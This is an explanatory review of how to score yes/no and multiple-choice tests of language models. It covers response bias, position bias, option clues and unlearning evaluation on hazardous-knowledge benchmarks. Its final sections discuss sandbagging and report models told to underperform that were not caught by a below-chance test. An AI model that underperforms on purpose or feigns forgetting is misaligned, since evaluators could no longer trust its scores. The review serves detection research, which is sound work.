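Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true statements answered yes and the share of false statements answered no. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it gives the same information on a different scale. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly at chance on both measures, whatever the mix of true and false statements, and neither needs a correction. But like plain accuracy, both fall as a knowledgeable model's criterion moves away from the middle, which lowers the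 lenient model's balanced accuracy by five points here.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the truth, with yes and true coded as 1, and no and false as 0. It is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, though software usually prints 0. It also depends on the proportion of true statements in the test. In the table, the lenient model scores higher than the even-handed one, 0.58 to 0.51. If both models kept the same hit and false-alarm rates on a test with 100 true and 100 false statements, the lenient model would score lower, 0.63 to 0.70.

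d' rates the three knowledgeable models about equally, which is what it is for, but it breaks down at the extremes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a case where every model's hit rate was close to 1, so that z(H) was stuck at about 2.75 after correction. Both d' and the criterion then depended only on the false-alarm rate. The paper warns that in this situation neither number can separate discrimination from bias.

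AUC needs graded scores. A tester who has only yes/no answers can plot one point, join it to the corners with straight lines and measure the area underneath, but that area equals balanced accuracy. With answer probabilities, AUC can detect knowledge even in a model that always says yes, which none of the other scores can do.

A report on a yes/no test should give the four raw counts and balanced accuracy, and AUC if the probabilities are available. Adding d' is also worthwhile when neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is close to 0 or 1.

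### Real models lean both ways

People tend to agree with whatever a survey asks them, an effect called acquiescence bias that survey researchers estimate at around 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same by asking five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", while the yes/no wording asked whether a clause was valid.

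On the 3,394 English questions, switching to yes/no made all five models choose the second option, now "no", more often, with increases from 31% for Llama-3.3-70B to 203% for Mistral-Small-24B. GPT-4o went from 1,265 such answers to 2,145. Correct rejections and misses both rose in every model (by 48% and 29% for GPT-4o), as they would under a stricter criterion. Asking "do you agree" had a less uniform effect. In GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, correct rejections rose while misses fell, so that wording must have changed more than the criterion.

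Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" whether it means disagreement or agreement. This is well supported for English when "no" means disagreement, but doubtful when it means agreement. Braun tests the second case with questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and finds that four of the five models say "no" more often than they answered "void" under the neutral wording. The natural comparison is with the number of "valid" answers, because a consistent model would say "no" for each clause it had called valid. By that standard, all five models said "no" too rarely. Llama-3.1-8B answered "valid" 2,915 times under the neutral wording but said "no" only 1,390 times when asked if it disagreed. A lean towards rejecting the statement would fit both results better than a lean towards a particular word.

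In German and Polish, the yes/no wording didn't shift answers in a consistent direction. In German, for example, it raised Mistral's count of "no" answers by 220% and lowered GPT-4o's by 24%. Braun used only legal texts and tried one prompt per wording.

Later work with more models found leanings towards both "yes" and "no" in English as well. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. By their figures, 15 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Models from the same family could differ sharply. Qwen 3's bias was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion and +0.28 at 8 billion.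 Llama-3.1-8B, which moved strongly towards "no" in Braun's English test, was almost neutral here (+0.03).

The smallest Qwen 3 model behaves almost like the hypothetical model that always says yes. It was right on about 94% of the questions whose answer was yes and 10% of those whose answer was no. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing. To expose such models, Hasan and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

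The floor catches constant responders well, but it mixes discrimination with bias. GPT-5.4-mini's floor is 0.455, below the coin-tosser's. Yet the model said yes to about 46% of the questions where yes was right and only 20% of those where no was right, which gives a d' of roughly 0.7. It could partly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it was reluctant to say yes.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on these biases. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of questions that asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 84.5% of the matching questions that used "not correct" or "not valid". English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so some of this difference may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. Either way, a tester who writes half the questions in each style mixes two response criteria. Hasan and colleagues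 turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the biases may be smaller in models that reason before answering.

Bias can also change between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, reports discrimination and criterion separately. Its positive criterion means a readiness to act, the reverse of the sign used here. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both rose, d' from 1.37 to 1.78 and the criterion from 0.13 to 0.47. A tester who looked only at how often the models acted when they should would see improvement in both cases, though discrimination clearly improved only in the second.

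### Yes/no questions about people a model should forget

Unlearning research has produced a model that says yes to everything. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time, and averaged the results over the five pairs.

They compared two main methods. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in, so that false biography crowds out the true one. Sun and colleagues call this obfuscation. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to spread its probability evenly across the options of multiple-choice questions about the person. (They tried a third method, NPO, but dropped it from the yes/no tests because it had damaged the model's other knowledge.)

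Both methods looked successful on open questions, such as where someone was born. Scores for overlap with the right answer fell from 53 to 21 after WHP+, which left the model mostly giving wrong answers, and to 11 after DF-MCQ, which left it mostly declining to answer.

Sun and colleagues then turned the open questions into yes/no questions. The proposed answer was true in 23 of these, a false answer from the WHP+ training passages in 291, and another false answer in 231. The prompt told DF-MCQ's model that it had to say yes or no. The table shows the share of questions answered yes, calculated from Sun and colleagues' accuracies. The figures in brackets are average entropies, which measure the model's uncertainty and run from 0 (certain) to 0.69 (evenly split between yes and no).

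| Model | True answers (23) | False answers used in WHP+ training (291) | Other false answers (231) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% (0.09) | 30.4% (0.29) | 47.7% (0.26) |
| After WHP+ | 100% (0.43) | 100% (0.46) | 100% (0.48) |
| After DF-MCQ | 77.6% (0.65) | 58.1% (0.66) | 65.5% (0.64) |

After WHP+, the model answers yes every time, so it scores 100% on the 23 true answers and 4% on all 545 questions pooled. A tester with only the true answers would conclude that WHP+ had removed nothing, while one who pooled all the questions might conclude that it had removed everything. The log-linear correction is also misleading here, giving a d' of about −0.9 against the 291 false answers.

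The model said yes to every false answer in both groups, the 291 and the 231. If WHP+ had only taught it a set of false facts, it should have said yes to the 291 but no to at least some of the 231. It did not do this for people outside the forget set, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to say yes whenever a target's name appeared. More training passages and larger updates strengthened this tendency. Across training settings, the better the model hid answers to open questions, the more often it said yes (a correlation of 0.84). A developer who tuned WHP+ using open questions alone would therefore tend to produce a model that says yes to everything about the target.

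The model said yes to every false alternative as well as every true answer, so its unchanged 100% on true answers can't show that the knowledge remained, as Sun and colleagues take it to. The entropies are slightly lower for true answers, so the model may have given yes a slightly higher probability when yes was right. An ROC curve built from the probability of yes on each question would show whether it did, but Sun and colleagues report only averages. Their multiple-choice test gives better evidence. With five options, the WHP+ model chose correctly 36.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing and 74.3% for the original model. The results ranged from 18% for one pair of people to 72% for another.

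DF-MCQ's results are harder to interpret. Its model said yes more often to true answers than to false ones, with a d' of about 0.6 against the first set of false answers and 0.4 against the second, so some knowledge may have survived. Sun and colleagues also tried false answers from DF-MCQ's own training questions and a new set of false answers. The model said yes to 74.5% and 69.4% of these, respectively, close to the 77.6% for true answers. They describe the model's behaviour as close to random guessing because its entropy is high. But the model leaned towards yes, and entropy has the same value whether a model leans towards yes or no.

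Twenty-three true items are too few to decide whether any knowledge survived. Each item is worth more than four percentage points, and a 95% interval for the 77.6% hit rate runs from about 57% to 90%. The low end would mean no discrimination, and the high end would mean a d' of about 1 against the first set of false answers. Even the original model's 23 out of 23 is compatible with a true hit rate of 85%. These intervals also treat the items as independent, although there were only two or three per person. The 522 false items can't make up for the shortage because they don't measure the hit rate. They do establish that the WHP+ model answers yes to nearly everything, which is the firmest result in the yes/no part of the study.

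### No published figures for hazardous knowledge

No published study appears to report d' and a criterion for questions that test hazardous knowledge. WMDP, the main public set of such questions, is multiple choice. Cacioli's work on factual questions used ordinary trivia and search questions.

The nearest match is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which computes both measures for refusals. An unsafe request counts as the signal and an explicit refusal as a yes, so a hit is a refused unsafe request and a false alarm is a refused safe one. A high d' on that test means that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which it could do without knowing the answer to any of them.

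## Multiple-choice tests: how a model scores above chance without knowing

A multiple-choice test such as WMDP removes the yes/no criterion, because a general readiness to say yes favours every option equally. But anything that favours one option over the others still affects the score, even if the model doesn't know the subject. For example, the model may tend to pick option A, or the right answer may be longer and more detailed than the wrong ones.

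### Letters and positions

Take an invented two-option test and a model with a d' of 1. If it has no preference between the two positions, it gets 76% right. Now suppose it adds a bonus b to whichever option comes first:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true option first}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'+b}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true option second}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

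With b = 1, the model gets 92% right when the true option comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the true option comes first half the time, the model averages 71%, five points below the 76% that an unbiased model with the same knowledge would score. If the true option comes first 70% of the time, the biased model scores about 80%, which is higher than the unbiased model. A tester can correct for the bias by measuring the two accuracies separately, since (z(0.92) + z(0.50))/√2 gives a d' of about 1.

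No formula this simple exists for four options, but the tester can move the right answer through every position and compare the accuracies. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does this in its multiple-choice test, using one version of each question per position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) made the same comparison for reward models, which score other models' answers during training. All of them had a position bias. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and the others favoured the first over the last.

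If the first option is always labelled A, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Researchers disagree about which matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which the letter mattered more than the position, and another in which 43 models leaned towards "A" even after the options were shuffled. It also cites Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering the options lowered performance by 13% to 75%.

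Right answers can also be spread unevenly across the letters, especially when a model wrote the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all underused D. A model that leans towards A when answering would gain points on a test that a Llama model wrote. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions. To prevent uneven placement, their prompt fixed the letter of the right answer in advance. It also told Claude to try not to make that answer the longest.

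The published remedy is to shuffle the options. *GYROval* reports that telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason step by step, so shuffling is the only workable fix when a tester sees only the model's text. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten shuffled responses to each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas. Position had only a weak effect overall, though some unevenness remained. The option representing Eastern Europe got 15.5% of its votes when it came first and 6.4% when it came eighth, compared with the 10% per position expected from an even spread. These figures pool all 17 models, so opposite preferences in different models could have cancelled out.

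Shuffling each question's options once takes almost no extra work and stops a bias from raising the score when some letters are correct more often than others, but the bias still lowers the score, as in the 71% above. Asking each four-option question in all four rotations shows how large the bias is, but takes four times as many queries. Some questions can't be shuffled without rewriting, such as at least one WMDP biology question with an option that refers to two others by their letters.

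Shuffling the answers also doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that always picks the same letter. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, point out that a developer could train a model to answer A every time, which would lower its score to about 25% whatever it knew. They conclude that a low multiple-choice score is necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. Counting how often the model chooses each letter would reveal this particular strategy.

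### Reading the answer

A tester can read the letter the model writes, or compare the probabilities the model gives each answer letter before it writes anything. For WMDP, Li and colleagues used the probabilities.

Reading the answer letter from a model's written reply requires a rule for finding it. When measuring confidence, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches backwards for a standalone letter. A reply that began "A good candidate is C" would count as A under this rule.

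Comparing probabilities avoids the search and takes only one pass through the model, but the tester has to decide what counts as an A. Suppose a model gives 30% to "B", 25% to "A", 20% to "a" and 5% to "b". The most probable single token is "B", but the two forms of A add up to 45% and the two forms of B to 35%. Easley and Farquhar saw many real cases in which combining equivalent tokens changed the answer. (They write of adding logits, but their example adds probabilities, which is the right calculation. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities.)

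The probabilities of the answer letters can also misrepresent what the model would have written. If a model gives 2% to A, 1% to B and 97% to the opening of a refusal, a scorer that looks only at the letters records a fairly confident A. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* also warns that if a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its first token is not the probability of its final answer.

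*MORABLES* (2025) notes that the two methods can differ only when the model samples its output with some randomness instead of always replying with its most probable letter. It also notes that token probabilities were not available for several hosted models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so outside testers had to work from the text.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, show how badly a text scorer can fail. They studied models that answer questions about images, and compared three scoring rules:

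- The letter rule takes the most probable letter.
- The strict rule accepts a reply only if it starts with the right letter or equals the text of the right option.
- The lenient rule accepts a reply if the right letter appears anywhere in it.

When the prompt included the options, the three rules ranked 20 models per benchmark almost identically. Some testing programs leave the options out, and the lenient rule failed under that setup. On the MMBench benchmark, it gave an untrained base model a score of 0.87 when the target was the right letter and 0.84 when the target was a wrong one, probably because an ordinary English sentence contains most of the letters from A to D. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these scores give a d' of about 0.13. Matching the text of the right option instead of its letter gave a score of 0.15.

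The lenient rule would have changed the study's conclusions. By the letter rule, models trained on a set of 100 questions scored 18 points higher on them than models that were not, on both benchmarks. By the lenient rule without options, the difference was 4 points on MMBench and −1 on ScienceQA, so a tester would have concluded that the models had never memorised the questions. Even with the options present, the lenient rule scored one model at 0.90 instead of 0.67 because it had begun listing several letters in its replies after a harsh unlearning run.

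Khan and colleagues recommend running the scorer on answers known to be right and wrong, and on a placebo, meaning a deliberately wrong letter scored as if it were right. A good scorer should give the placebo a much lower score. Testers can run this check on replies they have already collected, so it takes little time beyond setup.

### Clues in the options

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing documents about hazardous biology before training keeps a model ignorant of the subject. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. They planned to compare the models on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, so they first checked how well a model could do without knowing the answers, and found that always picking the longest option scored 46%.

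Three other models then received the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's reported training data ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

All three models were right on the same 405 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. Three models with these accuracies would all be right on only about 180 if their successes were unrelated, so they were probably responding to many of the same features. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 aside as answerable by shortcut and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. The strong filter in the table below removed more documents than the weak one.

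| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite fit together. Its scores on the two groups imply 39.3% overall.)

On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model's accuracy corresponds to a d' of about 0.6, and the filtered models' to between 0.3 and 0.35. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain this gap. Filtering might have removed examples of such questions, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points.

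Removing biology documents with the strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the 405 questions and by 9 points on the 868. The models can't have been relying only on surface clues in the 405, because the filter should then have made little difference to their score on those questions. Some options are probably recognisable as true biology without the question. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another possible explanation from a different experiment, in which WMDP scores often rose after they trained models on deliberately false biology documents. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the options.

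Other work suggests that success without the question can involve knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options. In one case, a model picked the only item that did not belong in a kitchen, and it failed once the researchers changed the right answer to a kitchen item. But in other cases, models recalled facts or eliminated options. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks for this by asking the model to guess the missing question. A second model judges whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

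Removing questions with clues therefore also removes some evidence of knowledge. It leaves a smaller test, on which a score near 35% has a margin of error of about three points.

The remaining questions may also contain clues. Based on its overall accuracy, Llama 3.3 must have answered about 291 of these 868 (34%) correctly without seeing the question. The filtered models scored about the same when given the questions. Llama 3.3 is a much larger model, but the comparison makes it hard to treat the filtered models' nine or ten points above chance as leftover knowledge.

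Screening also depends on which models do the screening. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested 400 legal questions that had passed a screen of this kind. Some models could still answer them from the options alone, while another scored at chance. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 differed by 18 points, while rewording the prompt changed any one model's score by no more than about six. A tester should therefore rerun the options-only check on the model under test.

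### Taking the options away

O'Brien and colleagues also built a fill-in-the-blank version of the biology test. The tester puts each of the four options after the question separately, so the options never appear together. The tester then calculates each option's average log-probability per unit of text and counts the option with the highest average as the model's answer. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out the 197 original questions that make sense only when the options are shown.

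| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 remaining questions | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

Gemma-3 4B beats the unfiltered model by eight or nine points on both multiple-choice versions, but the lead disappears on the fill-in version. Llama 3.1 and Tulu-3 also swap ranks. Some of the apparent difference in biology knowledge may therefore be a difference in skill at comparing options.

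The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering gave slightly lower scores on the fill-in version, so the format changed which safeguard looked better.

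A drop on the fill-in version doesn't prove that the multiple-choice score came from clues. The fill-in version is harder, because a model that half-remembers a fact can no longer rule out the alternatives. An answer's probability also depends on how natural the phrase sounds, as Cacioli's experiment with models' own wrong answers showed. The method takes four calculations per question, and the tester needs access to the model's probabilities.

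Open-ended questions are a stronger test, because the model has to produce the answer itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the model only the question, then has a second model decide whether the reply matches a reference answer. On two hard question sets where people also graded the replies, the second model agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with the human graders, as did a grading model that had no reference answer.

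The main drawback of open answers is that scoring them takes a second model, whose judgements also need checking. Simpler scoring methods can make it harder to tell what a model knows. Khan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and compared them with models that had not seen the biographies to be forgotten. When the scorer checked whether a reply named the right person, the first group scored 0.62 and the second scored 0. When it counted shared words, they scored 0.45 and 0.28, because biographies use much the same wording whoever they describe. Open answers also let a model refuse, so the score again depends partly on its willingness to answer.

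### Why 25% may be the wrong target

A model that had never learned the hazardous material could score above 25% on WMDP for several reasons. Researchers often treat 25% as the score of a model that has completely forgotten the material.

Some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. Their examples include how to change a file's permissions. An ideal unlearned model would keep answering those. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the whole cybersecurity test, so they assumed 58% on the harmless questions and chance on the other 108:

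$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

They regard 58% as conservative, because the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the expected score would be 37%. Sampling error matters less than this assumption. With only 128 questions read, the true share of harmless ones could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, so the expected score of 30% could be as low as about 28% or as high as about 33%.

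Their own method brought Gemma to 37%, close to the top of the range, because they stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%. The calculation assumes that the 108 hazardous questions contain no clues. Clues can raise scores considerably in unlearning tests. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma could answer more than 63% of the multiple-choice questions without any training on the authors. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background, and only one of its six options mentions Chilean history and culture. They removed all such questions before testing.

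A second reason is that the model may not have learned the answers from the forget set, the documents a developer tries to remove. A model trained without those documents would then still know the answers. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) looked for long keywords from WMDP's right answers in the texts its designers supplied for unlearning. They found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. This difference makes sense because Li and colleagues built the biology set from papers used to write the questions, but the cybersecurity set from a GitHub search for related topics.

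Even the 46.1% overstates the overlap. Hu and colleagues inspected the first five cybersecurity matches and judged only one to be genuine. In another, the matching word was "special", which the document used in an unrelated sense. They estimate that the texts taught the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five matches are too few to support that range. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, so the share of the whole test could be close to zero or as high as a third. The keyword search could also miss answers worded differently in the texts.

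The estimate is convenient for Hu and colleagues, because their unlearning method lowered cybersecurity scores by only 3 to 5 points. Still, the low keyword count and the way the texts were collected support their main point, that the cybersecurity test measures ability in the subject more than memory of those documents. A method can lower the score to 25% only by also removing knowledge that came from other sources.

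O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models never saw most of the hazardous biology documents, so they are close to a reference model retrained without them. They scored about 40% on the full biology test. Li and colleagues reported in the preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. The two sets of models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 29.3% is well below the filtered models' score. Besides removing hazardous knowledge, unlearning may have damaged Zephyr's ability to use clues or general biology. To find the right target score, a developer can train a reference model, which is expensive, or at least test the unlearned model on the screened questions and the fill-in version.

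Khan and colleagues could train reference models for comparison because the 100 questions whose removal they tested had been learned in a short final round of training. Reference models trained without those questions still answered 77% to 85% of them correctly, far above chance. Of 234 unlearned models, 64 lost so much ability that they scored below 70% on the material they were supposed to keep. These damaged models averaged between 30% and 42% on the questions to be forgotten, depending on the test setting, so a ranking that treated lower scores as better would have placed them among the most successful.

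Their MMBench data has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because the benchmark repeats questions with the options in a new order. If the rows are split at random, about half the questions the model is meant to forget also have a copy in the data it is meant to keep. Testers need to remove these duplicates before splitting the data.

Reordering the options also showed that some of the models had mostly memorised particular versions of the questions. When Khan and colleagues rotated the options, the advantage from training on a question fell from 18–21 points to 5–11 points for two of the three model types. They then trained one model type on four different orders of each question, so that it had to learn the content, and applied unlearning again. When the unlearned models got a ScienceQA question wrong in the original order, they got it right in every new order 25% of the time,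 compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%. This was a single training run of one model type, but the ScienceQA result suggests that a model can score low on the original questions and still have knowledge that reordering the options reveals.

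## Scores below chance: hidden knowledge, position habits or damage

Some models score below 25% on four-option questions, which is worse than guessing, and unlearning researchers disagree about what this means. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats a WMDP score close to 25% as the sign of success. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats a lower score as stronger unlearning, with no floor, so by that measure a model that scores 18% has forgotten more than one that scores 25%. A clinical psychologist might instead suspect that the model scoring 18% knows some of the answers and avoids them.

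### The argument from clinical testing

Clinicians use symptom validity tests when they suspect that someone is faking memory loss, deafness or another impairment. One common type is a forced-choice test, in which the person has to pick an answer even if they don't know which one is right. Someone with a real impairment has to guess, so they score close to chance. Someone who scores reliably below chance probably has some access to the right answers, because otherwise they couldn't avoid them.

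*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. In more than ten trials, Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in 1,000 attempts.

A run of wrong answers is weaker evidence against guessing when questions have more options, because a random guess is then more likely to be wrong. If a model guesses at random, the probability of ten wrong answers in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, with four options per question, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with ten.

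Even among people, many fakers don't score below chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that in laboratory studies the below-chance criterion catches 40% to 60% of people who fake an impairment and clears about 95% of genuine cases. If 100 of 1,000 people tested are faking and the criterion catches half of them, it flags 50 fakers and about 45 of the 900 genuine cases, so only about half of the people flagged are faking. A stricter threshold would flag fewer genuine cases but miss more fakers.

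A score significantly below chance is evidence of avoidance, but a score at chance doesn't show that someone answered honestly. In Orthey and colleagues' figures, some fakers don't score below chance. This contradicts a literal reading of the clinical review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, which calls a score significantly below chance the "sine qua non" indicator of malingering.

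### The binomial test

To decide whether a score is reliably below chance, a tester calculates how often a guesser would do that badly. If each of n questions gives a guesser the same chance p of being right, the probability of k or fewer right answers is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

A model that guesses on n questions, with probability p of getting each one right, gets np right on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). With 500 four-option questions, the average is 125 and the standard deviation is 9.7. A score of 90 is 3.6 standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would score that low or lower only about once in 9,000 tests.

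With 100 questions, the same percentage is 18 right answers. A guesser would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 18 is only 1.6 standard deviations low. A guesser scores 18 or less about 6% of the time, so that score is not clearly below chance.

Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply the binomial distribution to hearing tests with up to 100 trials. When a score is too low, they suspect malingering or a systematic error by the listener, examiner or equipment. But they compare their 5% threshold with the probability of exactly k right answers, instead of k or fewer. Their rule would flag a score of 18 out of 100 because exactly 18 has a probability of 2.5%. With 500 questions the rule would fail, because even the most likely score, 125, has a probability of only 4%. A tester should add up the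 probabilities of all scores from 0 to k, as in the formula above.

A model can score significantly below chance even if it recognises fewer than half of the right answers. Suppose it recognises the right answer to some share of the questions, avoids it every time, and guesses on the rest. To score 18%, it needs to recognise only 28% of the answers, since 0.25 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.18.

The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions consist of 250 questions that each appear twice, and the model answers both copies alike, the standard deviation rises to 13.7 and a score of 90 is only 2.6 standard deviations below chance. Khan and colleagues found repeated questions in MMBench, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

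### How a model that knows nothing can score below chance

The binomial test is a way to check whether luck explains a low score. Even if luck is ruled out, the cause may not be hidden knowledge, because a model with no knowledge may answer by habit instead of guessing evenly.

Take a model that always picks D on a 500-question test where D is right 90 times. It scores 18%, 3.6 standard deviations below chance, without using the questions at all. If D were right 125 times, the same model would score exactly 25%. More generally, if a model's choice of letter has nothing to do with the right answer, its expected score is

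$$\sum_{j} q_j\, k_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of its answers that go to letter j and $k_j$ is the share of questions for which j is right. Statisticians use the same sum for chance agreement between two raters. For the model that always picks D, it is 1 × 0.18. A tester should compare a low score with this figure as well as with 25%.

Habits that depend on the text of the options can have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest option was right on 46% of WMDP's biology questions. One of the three shorter options is right on the other 54%, so a model that picked at random among those three would score 18%. On all 1,273 questions, that is nearly six standard deviations below chance. Rotating the options wouldn't change this score, because it doesn't change which option is longest.

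### Models told to underperform

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the clinical argument could detect sandbagging in language models. Cacioli preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

Three small open models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, making 24,000 trials in total. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. One set instructed the models to underperform on purpose. Cacioli planned to continue with below-chance detection only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10% under that set.

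The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law. The table shows the range of scores across the four subjects, including scores from when models were instead instructed to pick the option least likely to be right.

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0–63.2% | 26.8–61.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7–62.6% | 22.4–60.4% | 3.0–8.4% |
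| Llama-3-8B | 26.4–57.6% | 15.6–41.8% | 10.8–34.3% |

The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed far more of its answers, but it did so by favouring two letters, E (31.8%) and F (26.1%). On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

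Qwen and Phi scored below chance when told to pick the least likely option. Each model answered only about 167 questions per subject under this instruction. Only the four lowest scores, between 2.4% and 3.0%, pass Cacioli's significance threshold, although he writes that the low scores would pass it. With the subjects pooled, both models were clearly below chance. Qwen averaged 5.7% and Phi 5.0%, each more than 3.5 standard deviations below chance.

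Picking the least likely option takes less knowledge than these scores might suggest. By the forced-choice formula, a model with a d' of 1 gets about 34% right on ten options. If it instead picks the option with the least evidence, it is right only about 1.5% of the time. Qwen's physics scores, 33.8% and 3.0%, are close to these figures.

Qwen and Phi therefore had enough knowledge to avoid right answers but didn't do so when told to underperform. The below-chance test missed all three models, so an ordinary score doesn't show that a model performed as well as it could.

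### Rotating the options

The pilot always showed MMLU-Pro's options in their original order, so Llama might have favoured E and F because of the wrong answers in those positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the test on the same 2,000 questions, asking each one in its original order and again with the options rotated by one to nine places. Only Llama's response to the instruction to underperform was strong enough for the main analysis, with its accuracy falling from 38.0% to 21.7%.

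Llama chose each letter about as often after the options were rotated as before. It chose E on 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% in the rotated order, and its shares for F and G changed by less than a percentage point. In the rotated version, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If a tester had looked only at questions with the answer at A, the 4.3% would have looked like deliberate avoidance, since chance is 10%.

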